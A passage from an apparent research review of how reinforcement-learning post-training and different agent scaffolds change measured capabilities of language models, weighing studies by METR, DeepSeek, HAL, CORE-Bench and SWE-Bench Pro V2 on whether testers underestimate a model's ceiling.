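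A tester who had only put a scaffold around the pretrained GPT-4 would therefore have badly underestimated it. METR recommends training a model to follow instructions and act as a basic agent before testing it for dangerous abilities. Anyone who obtains the pretrained weights can do that training too. Someone who obtains the post-trained weights can train the model beyond the developer's post-training, using methods that OpenAI's interface did not offer METR.

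### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

METR tentatively concluded that a competently post-trained model is hard to improve dramatically. Soon afterward, in late 2024, developers began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, which severely tested that conclusion. The effect of this training is hard to isolate for most commercial models because companies rarely disclose which of them share a pretrained model. For OpenAI's models, outsiders rely on reconstructions such as AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, which the group calls a best guess.

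The Chinese company DeepSeek published a much cleaner comparison in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It post-trained one pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, in several ways and tested the results on the 2024 AIME:

| Version of DeepSeek-V3-Base | Score |
|---|---|
| At the start of reinforcement learning | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (conventional post-training) | 39.2% |
| R1-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | 77.9% |
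| R1-Zero with majority voting | 86.7% |
| R1 (example answers and reinforcement learning) | 79.8% |

R1-Zero learned without any human solutions. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and a program gave each a reward r, mainly for a correct result. The training then computed how far each answer stood above or below its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

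Training made answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and only one of the 16 is correct. That answer gets an A of about 3.9 and each of the others about −0.26, so a rare success has a strong influence. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same, so the model learns nothing from that problem. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps with 32 problems each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers.

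The step from 39.2% to 79.8% is the fairest test of METR's conclusion, since DeepSeek-V3 had already had competent post-training. That gain is about 1.8 on the S-curve scale, five times the 0.36 that METR's scaffolding added to GPT-4, although the tasks are too different for an exact comparison. So a well post-trained model could still improve a great deal with a new training method, but METR's conclusion still holds for people who can change only the scaffold.

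The gain also varied by task. *DeepSeek-R1* reports no huge improvement over DeepSeek-V3 on software engineering, where tests ran too slowly for large-scale reinforcement learning. METR's test used agent tasks, many of which were closer to software work than to competition mathematics.

The rise from 15.6% overstates the effect of training alone, for two reasons. During training the answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the score jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, so some of the gain is from inference compute. The starting score also came from a pretrained model with a plain template, and the "Alright" example shows how sensitive such models can be to their first words. In addition, DeepSeek-V3-Base may have picked up some reasoning before its own post-training began, because its pretraining data included web pages with many answers written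 by OpenAI's models.

Other developers have described large gains of this kind in less detail. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that most of the improvements in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came from post-training. Developers of the open model OLMoE raised its average score on their own set of tests from 35 to 48 without changing most of its pretraining.

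### Does the training add ability or reveal it?

Interconnects argues that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies behaviour that the pretrained model already has. Its main evidence is how little data reinforcement learning needs. Researchers had tried to teach models mathematics with millions of worked solutions, but reinforcement learning on a few thousand automatically checked problems then produced far better results. That would be surprising if the model were learning the mathematics from scratch.

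Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. If the training adds ability, the trained model should solve problems that the pretrained model can't solve in any number of attempts, so they compared the two by pass@k. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the pretrained models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts, on mathematics, code and problems with images. On one mathematics benchmark, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters led its trained counterpart by about 9 points at k = 128. With longer training, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

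With so many attempts, a model could get some numerical answers right by luck. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable word problems in GSM8K, and found that the pretrained model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. The same crossover appeared on code benchmarks, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

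Another of their arguments is weaker. They measured the perplexity of the trained model's answers under the pretrained model, which is low when the pretrained model assigns high probability to the tokens on average. Because it was low, they concluded that the pretrained model would probably have produced such answers itself. But they used only two problems, and an average over thousands of tokens can hide a few unlikely but decisive ones. If an answer of 6,000 tokens depends on ten choices to which the pretrained model gives a probability of 10% each, those choices raise its perplexity by only about 0.4%, but the chance of making all of them is one in ten billion. The finding that only 4% of tokens account for most of the gain suggests this could happen in practice.

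Yue and colleagues accept that some post-training can add ability. Distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, lifted the whole pass@k curve above that of the pretrained model. The researchers attribute the limits of reinforcement learning to how current methods explore, and suggest that much longer training or many-step interaction with an environment might do better. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also points to exploration, arguing that the model makes no correct attempts at the problems that most need a new way of reasoning, so training has nothing to reinforce.

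The replies mostly use artificial tasks, where researchers can control what the model knew beforehand. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), reinforcement learning in stages raised a model's pass rate to 100% on a family of synthetic puzzles. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) pretrained a small model from scratch on simple rewriting steps, so its training data was fully known. The researchers could then classify every later solution exactly and check whether reinforcement learning had built those steps into higher-level strategies. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes gains on artificial tasks to the model learning to combine small skills into longer chains that it did not produce before the training. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model can learn even behaviour that starts with a negligible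 probability, if the rewards are correct and frequent enough to guide the model towards it.

On ordinary mathematics, the 2026 results look more like those of Yue and colleagues. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the trained model led the pretrained model by more than 9 points at one attempt per problem, but at 256 attempts it solved 61.4% of the problems and the pretrained model solved 61.6%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got right only after a short period of training. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, though this is a lenient test because that model already succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts. The paper also reports that longer training can add modest real improvements in reasoning.

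The steps before reinforcement learning also seem to matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to models that had not finished pretraining, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning only made existing successes more reliable. But 32 attempts may be too few to reveal the crossover, which sometimes appeared only after hundreds of attempts.

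Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect depends on what the model can do when training starts, so the dispute has no general answer. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent. If it has every component skill but can't put them together, training may teach it to combine them. If it lacks a component, it probably needs examples first. Qu tested this on three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, with two operations on five-digit strings: rotating the digits and adding three to the first digit. After supervised training on each operation separately, all three models performed both almost perfectly. On 150 problems that required a sequence of both, none produced a correct solution in 64 attempts per problem.

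Reinforcement learning then left two of the three models at zero, including Qwen3-1.7B. After being given 100 examples of combined operations, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6.4% of the problems on the first attempt, and reinforcement learning raised that to 45.2%. Its pass@64 also rose, from 18.0% to 48.2%, so the training did more than make the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

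Qu's account fits the published results better than either side of the dispute does. Reinforcement learning on mathematics has mostly made models reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally. It can add ability when something such as examples, easier problems or partial rewards helps the model get started. But nearly all the evidence comes from fairly short training runs on models with at most 32 billion parameters, and leading developers now train much larger models for much longer.

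### Can a scaffold replace the training?

If reasoning training only reveals what a model can already do, a good enough scaffold might reveal it too. Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *NeuReasoner* with Qwen3 models, which have a trained "thinking" mode that can be turned on or off. They left it off and had the model choose two specialised prompts at each step from a catalogue of ten, run them as separate calls and combine the results. The catalogue included prompts for breaking up the question and for tracking constraints. AMC, in the table, is another mathematics competition.

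| | 8 billion parameters: AIME | AMC | 32 billion parameters: AIME | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 25.6% | 59.8% | 36.7% | 69.5% |
| Thinking on | 74.4% | 87.6% | 63.3% | 86.3% |
| Scaffold, thinking off | 29.2% | about 50% | about 69% | 88.6% |

The scaffold matched the trained mode with the larger model, but with the smaller one it recovered less than a tenth of the trained mode's gain on AIME and lowered the score on AMC. This kind of scaffold requires the model to plan, delegate and check, and the smaller model may not do those things well enough to benefit.

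The match at 32 billion parameters is less impressive than it looks. The scaffold could run Python on these benchmarks and the thinking mode could not. The larger model's thinking score on AIME is also 11 points below the smaller model's, which suggests that something in the set-up held the larger model back. Even with the thinking mode off, the model had been through Qwen's reasoning training, so the scaffold may have drawn on abilities from that training. The result is therefore weak evidence of what someone could get from the pretrained model alone.

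Javadov and colleagues also tested the scaffold on seven tasks from cognitive psychology, using 11 to 39 model calls per decision. The scaffold did better than the thinking mode on learning from rewards and about equally well on judging probabilities. On average across the three model sizes, it did worse on a gambling task with changing odds and a task about when to stop taking risks. When the plain model used the same number of calls to vote on or revise its answers, it usually did worse than the scaffold, so the scaffold's structure helped beyond the extra compute.

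### What this means for a ceiling

If reinforcement learning only reveals ability the pretrained model already has, the most it can achieve is roughly that model's pass@k at a large k, which testers can estimate before training. A user who can't change the weights could get close to that limit by sampling many answers and using a good verifier to pick the correct one. The training would then mainly reduce the number of attempts needed for the same successes. There would still be a lot of room for improvement. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, each left the trained model's single-attempt accuracy more than 40 points below the pretrained model's pass@256.

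This measurement may still underestimate the ceiling. Zhang and colleagues' mixture of the two models, which borrowed 4% of its tokens, solved 67.5% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, about 6 points more than either model alone. Its lead was statistically significant over the trained model but narrowly missed significance over the pretrained model.

If training can add ability, the ceiling depends on how much training someone can afford, which examples they have and whether a stronger model exists to learn from, rather than on what the pretrained model can achieve in its own attempts. Distillation makes public weights hard to assess, because they can be trained to do more each time a better teacher model appears. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most developers used to put about 100 times as much compute into pretraining as into post-training,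 but post-training had begun to grow much faster. Once post-training uses about as much compute as pretraining, holding the pretrained model fixed is no longer much of a restriction.

Even a score of zero is hard to interpret. In Qu's experiment, all three models failed each of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts, yet one of them, Gemma-3-1B, solved 47.6% on the first attempt after reinforcement learning without any examples of combined operations. Qu later found in the logs that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before this training. Those rare successes, which the test results had not revealed, were probably enough for reinforcement learning to begin improving the model.

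## The same model under different scaffolds

METR's 2024 experiment found that a better scaffold improved GPT-4's performance only a little. In comparisons with newer models, the gap between two scaffolds ranges from zero to 48 points, and it depends heavily on how bad the worse scaffold was.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Before collecting data for the GAIA study of June 2026, Starace registered four predictions and a plan for the analysis, so that nobody could fit the hypotheses to the results afterwards. The study ran Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 139 questions, three times each. It used three scaffolds:

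- ReAct.
- Planner-actor-rater: one role divides up the task, another carries out the steps with tools, and a third reviews the progress and asks for revisions.
- Planner-then-executor: the model writes a plan without any tools, and a fresh prompt then carries it out.

For each model, Starace took the difference between its best and worst scaffold. On the 86 harder questions, the gaps in percentage points were:

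| Model | Counting technical errors as wrong answers | Leaving technical errors out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

The errors occurred mostly because the connection to Anthropic's service sometimes returned a code that the software couldn't read when a model fetched a web page. About a fifth of Opus's attempts in the two planning scaffolds never finished. The headline gap of 28 points (84% against 56%) excludes these attempts, which is fair only if the questions that triggered the fault were no harder than the rest. Questions that need many web pages may well be harder, so the true gap for Opus is probably between 14 and 28 points.

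The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct ran unmodified from a standard software package, with a web browser that the model has to steer from page to page, while the planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Starace had meant to give all three the same tools and acknowledges that any comparison with ReAct mixes the effect of the loop with that of the tools. With errors excluded, planner-actor-rater multiplied Opus's odds of a correct answer by about 3.3 compared with ReAct, and planner-then-executor by about 3.6. Two quite different loops with the same tools did almost equally well, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the 28 points is due to planning.

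A third departure from the plan was to leave the models' reasoning modes off, because pilot runs had shown that their cost was hard to predict. People would normally turn reasoning on for hard questions, and the models then already make their own plans. The study doesn't show how much of the gap would remain with reasoning on.

Only one of the four predictions fully held, namely that at least one model would show a gap of 10 points or more on the easier questions. Starace expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffold, but they did not do so consistently. Starace also predicted that planner-actor-rater would beat ReAct only on the harder questions, but it clearly did so there only for Anthropic's models. The remaining prediction was that planner-then-executor would help most with questions that come with a document to read. It did so in one of ten combinations of model and difficulty,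 and that result vanished when Starace left out the errors. This test was weak because only 16 questions had such documents, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already got all the harder ones right with ReAct.

Planning could also lower scores. Haiku answered only 22.6% of the easier questions with the planner-then-executor scaffold, 23 points less than with its best scaffold. Someone who wants a model's best performance evidently has to try several scaffolds, because they can't predict which will work best.

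The better scaffolds did not succeed by using more tool calls or tokens. On the harder questions, averaged over the five models, ReAct made 22 tool calls and wrote 4,800 tokens per attempt, while planner-then-executor made 6.4 calls and wrote 2,900 tokens. Gemini with planner-then-executor was the most accurate combination on those questions, at 86%, and the cheapest, at 23 cents per correct answer, compared with $1.20 for Sonnet with planner-actor-rater.

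### Plain scaffolds against products

METR tracks progress with the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. It mostly measures this with two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals. Sceptics wondered whether these scaffolds could match Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. METR compared them directly in February 2026.

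It already had results for Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so it ran Opus with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex. It compared the scaffolds by bootstrapping, which resamples the data at random many times and counts how often a result recurs. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe may have been slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

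METR looked for reasons the products might have underperformed. It raised the token budget for Opus with Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the result. It also found in the transcripts that GPT-5 with Codex often finished by offering further help, although there was no user. Opus with Claude Code sometimes kept following its to-do list after the plan had turned out badly, and in one task it used up most of its limited queries on a script that didn't print the answers. Both products are mainly for people who check in on the work, but nobody does that in METR's tasks.

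METR thinks that better prompts could have moderately improved the products' results, and that the version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have done better in Codex. A test like this could also have missed a moderate real advantage. Still, the comparison was demanding, because each product was compared with whichever of METR's own two scaffolds seemed to work better for its model. Preliminary results suggested that Opus did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

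A specialist scaffold can do much better than Claude Code in the field it was built for. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 146 problems in spatial biology, the study of where in a tissue particular genes are active. The agent gets real experimental data and has to recover a known result. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 38.4% in a minimal scaffold, 48.1% with Claude Code and 61.7% with an agent called Latch. The 13.6-point gain from Claude Code to Latch is larger than the 10-point gap between Opus 4.5 and the cheaper Sonnet 4.5 in the minimal scaffold.

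Workman and colleagues work at LatchBio, which makes Latch. They also wrote the benchmark and describe it as a tool for developing agents, so some of the gain may come from tuning to these particular problems. The minimal scaffold also looks like a weak baseline. Opus stopped after an average of 2.8 steps with it, and succeeded in 26% of the runs that ended after one step but half of those with six or more.

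On quality control, Opus scored 22% in the minimal scaffold and 56% in Latch. Those problems depend on choosing thresholds that suit this kind of data, and a specialist's prompts and tools could supply that knowledge. On problems about spatial patterns, Claude Code scored 67% and Latch 57%, but each category has so few problems that the order could easily be due to chance.

Another scientific benchmark, *DeltaScience* (2026), found that HY4 scored 11.0 points higher with the DSH scaffold than with CodeBuddy (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 15.4). Replacing HY4 with a smaller model from the same family or with a DeepSeek model, while keeping the scaffold fixed, changed the score by only 5 to 6 points. Part of the gain from DSH came from avoiding timeouts, but a gain of 8.6 points remained among runs that finished on time.

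Very small tests can produce gaps like these by luck. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's score on customer-service tasks varied by 27 points across four scaffolds. Each scaffold was tested once on each of 15 tasks, so the 27-point gap was a difference of four tasks. With a success rate near one half, each score has a standard error of about 13 points, and comparing the highest and lowest of four scores widens the gap.

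### The gaps on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The largest gaps between scaffolds come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which describes 21,730 runs of 9 models on 9 benchmarks for coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Most of the benchmarks have a specialist scaffold with prompts and tools for that kind of task. On several of these, the same models also ran in a "generalist" scaffold, which is the same for every benchmark and has the model take every action by writing Python code.

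SWE-bench Verified Mini is a random selection of 50 of the 500 hand-checked bugs. These are some of the scores that *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, the leaderboard's page for it, gives for SWE-agent and the generalist scaffold:

| Model | SWE-agent | Generalist | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% | 34 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 46% | 12% | 34 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 54% | 6% | 48 |

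*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses these gaps as evidence that the scaffold often matters more than the model, at least for long tasks and for leading models of similar strength. Most scores come from a single run, but chance can't explain gaps this large, because the standard error of a difference between two such scores is about 10 points.

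The pattern across models, though, suggests that OpenAI's models and the generalist scaffold did not work together properly. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o3 and both versions of o4-mini fixed between 44% and 54% of the bugs in their better scaffold and between 0% and 12% in the other. No Claude model scored below 24% in either scaffold. The run in which o3 fixed nothing cost $586, more than the run in which it fixed 46%.

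Such faults are common. Kapoor and colleagues report that a change to OpenAI's API broke several scaffolds for o3 and o4-mini until the team repaired them. In the logs of three other benchmarks, they found that about 40% of the failed tasks involved an obstacle such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file. A fault can also raise a score. One customer-service scaffold contained examples from the benchmark itself, and the team discovered this only after paying for the runs.

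Kapoor and colleagues report that the specialist scaffolds generally did better than the generalist, beating it in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, which has 45 tasks where the agent must reproduce a published paper's results from its code. But even a specialist scaffold can work poorly with a new model.

When Claude Opus 4.5 appeared in November 2025, it solved 42% of CORE-Bench Hard with CORE-Agent, the benchmark's specialist scaffold. The leaderboard's page on the model, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, lists 33% with the generalist scaffold. About a week after the first results, the researcher Nicholas Carlini showed the CORE-Bench team that the same model solved 78% with Claude Code. The score rose to 95% after the team corrected grading errors, and the team announced the result in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

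| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

If the team had tested Opus 4.5 only with CORE-Agent, it would have looked worse than its predecessor. The team suggested that Anthropic may have trained the newer models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one.

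METR's result slightly favours the second explanation. METR tested the same model and found that Claude Code was no better than a plain ReAct loop. If Opus 4.5 needed Claude Code to perform well, ReAct should have done clearly worse. The tasks were different, so this is only weak evidence that a simple scaffold that leaves the decisions to the model can be a stronger baseline than an elaborate one from a year earlier.

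### A regression and what it holds constant

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used HAL data in 2026 to ask whether scaffolds or models explain more of the differences between scores. They put the scores on the S-curve's scale and predicted each one from the benchmark and the logarithm of the run's cost, which explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

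The design gives scaffolds some advantages. Most specialist scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so the regression can fit the scaffold's effect to that benchmark, whereas each model gets a single number that has to fit every benchmark it ran on. Holding cost constant also removes part of the difference between models, because better models tend to be more expensive. The regression therefore describes value for money more than raw ability. Gundlach and colleagues call the work a first pass, and they stress that the results are relative to one generalist scaffold and that the specialist scaffolds might be overfitted to their benchmarks.

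Their best-known figure is that a specialist scaffold can reach the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so this saving would be worth two years of progress. But the figure compares the cheapest way to reach a given accuracy in each scaffold, and the two may use different models. On *CORE-Bench Hard*, the leaderboard with the largest savings, no model's cost differs by more than about six times between scaffolds. A hundredfold saving there must come largely from a good scaffold letting a cheap model do work that would otherwise need an expensive one. That is valuable to a customer, but it isn't a hundredfold gain for any one model. Kapoor and colleagues' example of a ninefold difference in cost at almost equal accuracy has the same problem, since it compares GPT-5 in one scaffold with Claude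 Sonnet 4 in another.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), a more elaborate analysis of HAL data, estimated separate contributions from models, scaffolds, benchmarks, tasks and their combinations. It found roughly even odds on whether models or scaffolds varied more in overall strength, but an 84% probability that changing the scaffold affects which particular tasks an agent solves more than changing the model does. A new scaffold can help an agent solve some tasks and make it fail others, leaving the total unchanged.

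Kapoor and colleagues also measured how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They estimated agreement at 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, though the second estimate is very uncertain. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better in one scaffold and OpenAI models did better in the other.

### How a scaffold can account for 0.3% of the variance

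Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict all this in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, leaving 642 with sounder tests and instructions, and ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds. Mini-swe-agent offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
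|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Dan and colleagues attribute 32% of the variance to the task, 2.7% to the model, 0.3% to the scaffold and 0.4% to how well a scaffold suits a model. The remaining 65% is variation between runs on the same task. The scaffold's small share doesn't prove that scaffolds hardly matter, since the same reasoning would imply that models hardly matter either.

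The percentages are so small because they are shares of the variance in single outcomes, each either solved or failed. If an agent solves a share p of its tasks, that variance is p(1 − p), or about 0.057 for the average of 94% here. The three scaffolds averaged 94.3%, 92.2% and 95.2%, and the variance among those averages is about 0.00016, which is 0.3% of 0.057. A leaderboard compares averages over hundreds of tasks, where the luck of single runs mostly cancels. Excluding the variance due to tasks and luck, the model accounts for about 80% of the rest, the scaffold for 9% and the fit between them for 11%.

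Those shares are close to what other experiments report. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, for a total of 8,025 runs. The scaffold and its fit with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance in average scores, and no scaffold was best across models and tasks.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified. Across all the runs, the model accounted for 53% of the variation in ability and the scaffold for 38%, but 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so the two effects could not be separated for those models. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 runs in which models and scaffolds overlapped. In these runs, the model accounted for 81% of the variation, the scaffold for 14% and the pairing of the two for 5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark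 of command-line tasks, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

The scaffold can account for a small share of the variation in results and still have a large effect. In Bulut's overlapping runs, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise the chance of solving a task from 50% to about 72%. The scaffold's share is small mainly because the models differed even more. The public runs date from October 2023 to September 2026 and solved between 0.4% and 79% of the bugs, and a scaffold is unlikely to make up for three years of progress in models. The estimates are also rough. With ten models and ten scaffolds, the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

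When models are similar, changing the scaffold can affect scores more than changing the model, even if the reverse is true across a whole leaderboard. Zhang, Xu and colleagues point to the original SWE-Bench Pro, where six leading models differed by only 4.9 points in one standard scaffold, while moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that scaffold to Claude Code added 9.5 points. The differences are smaller in SWE-Bench Pro V2, where GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 averaged 96.2% and 97.1%, and changing the scaffold moved them by 0.9 and 1.7 points respectively. Almost all of the variance due to models in V2 comes from Inkling, which is clearly weaker.

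High scores also make differences between scaffolds look smaller. Inkling scored 7.5 points higher with OpenCode than with Pi, which cut its failures by nearly half. On the S-curve's scale, that gain is equivalent to a rise from 50% to 67%. On a set of 51 especially hard tasks from the same benchmark, Inkling solved 21 with Pi and 32 with OpenCode. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of them in every scaffold, so the test's ceiling doesn't fully explain why its scores were so close.

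Token use is another source of disagreement. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and twice as many with mini-swe-agent, for nearly the same accuracy. Gundlach and colleagues' measure would count that as a substantial advantage for Pi, while Dan and colleagues' shares of variance do not reflect it. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million tokens in any scaffold, so the scaffold's effect on token use also depends on the model.

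The remaining difference is in the scaffolds. SWE-Bench Pro V2 uses three working general coding scaffolds, and Dan and colleagues patched the test machines so that each would install. The widest gaps on HAL come from a scaffold that some models could barely use.

### Avoidable loss and remaining room

For someone who wants to know a fixed model's ceiling, a gap between two scaffolds can mean two very different things. Let S(bad), S(good) and S(best) be a model's scores in a poor scaffold, a competent one and the best that anyone could build within the same budget. Then

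avoidable loss = S(good) − S(bad)

remaining room = S(best) − S(good)

A tester who already uses a competent scaffold has no avoidable loss, so the scaffold's share of the elicitation gap is just the remaining room. Because S(best) is unknown, any measured improvement over a good scaffold gives only a lower bound on that room.

Most of the famous gaps between scaffolds reflect avoidable losses under the weaker one. o4-mini's rise from 6% to 54% shows how badly a test can underestimate a model, which is a good reason to read the logs, but it gives no reason to think that an attacker could add another 48 points to the 54%. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that scaffolds for their medical agents usually differed more in how often the agent gave any answer than in the quality of answers to questions that were answered under every scaffold.

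METR's comparison and SWE-Bench Pro V2 found little or no difference between competent scaffolds, except in the case of Inkling. This makes it less likely that a tester with a working general scaffold is missing much capability that the popular products would elicit. It is weaker evidence about S(best), because the scaffolds tested have similar designs. ReAct, Codex and mini-swe-agent are all simple loops, and Claude Code is a simple loop with helpers.

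A few results improve on a scaffold that was already respectable. One is Latch's 13.6-point gain over Claude Code. Zhang, Xu and colleagues list another, in which an automated procedure repeatedly revised the scaffold around GPT-5.4 and raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. Both gains may come partly from fitting the scaffold to the benchmark. Improving on a good general scaffold could plausibly add 7 to 14 points on some tasks, but we can't tell what is typical from two selected successes.

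Saturated benchmarks can't show how much a better scaffold would improve a model. According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 97% with mini-swe-agent in September 2026, so a better scaffold could add at most 3 points.

Combining scaffolds may also help, if they solve different tasks. GLM-5.3 solved 15 tasks with mini-swe-agent that it failed with Pi, and 21 the other way round. It solved about 96% of the tasks with each scaffold and 98.9% with at least one of them. Runs vary so much that a second run in the same scaffold would probably have produced much of that gain, and a user would still need a verifier to choose between the results. But Hardy and colleagues' finding suggests that some of the gain is due to the scaffolds. If so, the best result from any single scaffold understates what the model can do.

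Gundlach and colleagues advise running several scaffolds and taking the best score to measure maximum capability. That is sensible, although on a small benchmark the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. The harder problem is that testers can't tell which of the two gaps they are facing. In November 2025, CORE-Agent, a specialist scaffold from the benchmark's developers, had produced the highest score on the leaderboard. Testers could have taken its 42% for Opus 4.5 as S(good) and assumed that any further gains were still to be discovered. A week later, the 42% turned out to be S(bad), and at least 36 points of the shortfall had been avoidable.

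## Whether gains shrink as models and scaffolds improve

CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had helped weaker models but may have hindered Claude Opus 4.5. Cases like this can suggest that scaffolds are becoming less important, which could mean either that the same scaffold adds less to a strong model than to a weak one, or that further work on scaffolds adds less and less to the same model. Testing the first claim requires comparing the same two scaffolds on several models, while testing the second requires trying a series of scaffolds on one model. Either claim could be true without the other, and only the second bears directly on how much scaffolding can improve an existing model, because that model's weights are fixed.

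### The same scaffold on stronger models

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, began with the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, where some Claude models appear in several scaffolds. The table gives each model's score in mini-swe-agent, the minimal scaffold, and the points that more elaborate ones added:

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
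| Score in mini-swe-agent | 52.8% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| Added by SWE-agent | 9.6 | 4.1 | no entry |
| Added by OpenHands | 13.6 | 5.5 | no entry |
| Added by a scaffold listed as "Tools" | 10.4 | 7.5 | 5.6 |

The higher starting scores don't explain the decline, because the gain from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, also falls by more than half on the S-curve's scale, from 0.57 to 0.25. But Hu and colleagues did not run these tests themselves, and the scaffolds may have changed between entries.

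For their own experiment, they ran five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models in mini-swe-agent and OpenCode, with reasoning modes off. On 300 bugs from SWE-Bench Pro, OpenCode's lead narrowed from 6 percentage points (18 bugs) with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 (8 bugs) with the strongest. Chance could easily produce a change of that size, although a gradual decline across five models is harder to attribute to chance. The strongest Qwen model also used about twice as many input tokens in OpenCode as in mini-swe-agent to fix those 8 additional bugs.

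The DeepSeek models didn't follow the same pattern. OpenCode hardly helped DeepSeek-R1, the weakest of them, and helped the middle models more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest, scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-swe-agent. Hu and colleagues suggest a threshold effect, in which a model must be good enough to use the extra scaffolding, but a very good one can solve many of the tasks without it. The tool-use data are consistent with weaker models being unable to use the scaffolding well, since R1 made only about 8 tool calls per bug in OpenCode, while the next model, V3, made about 35.

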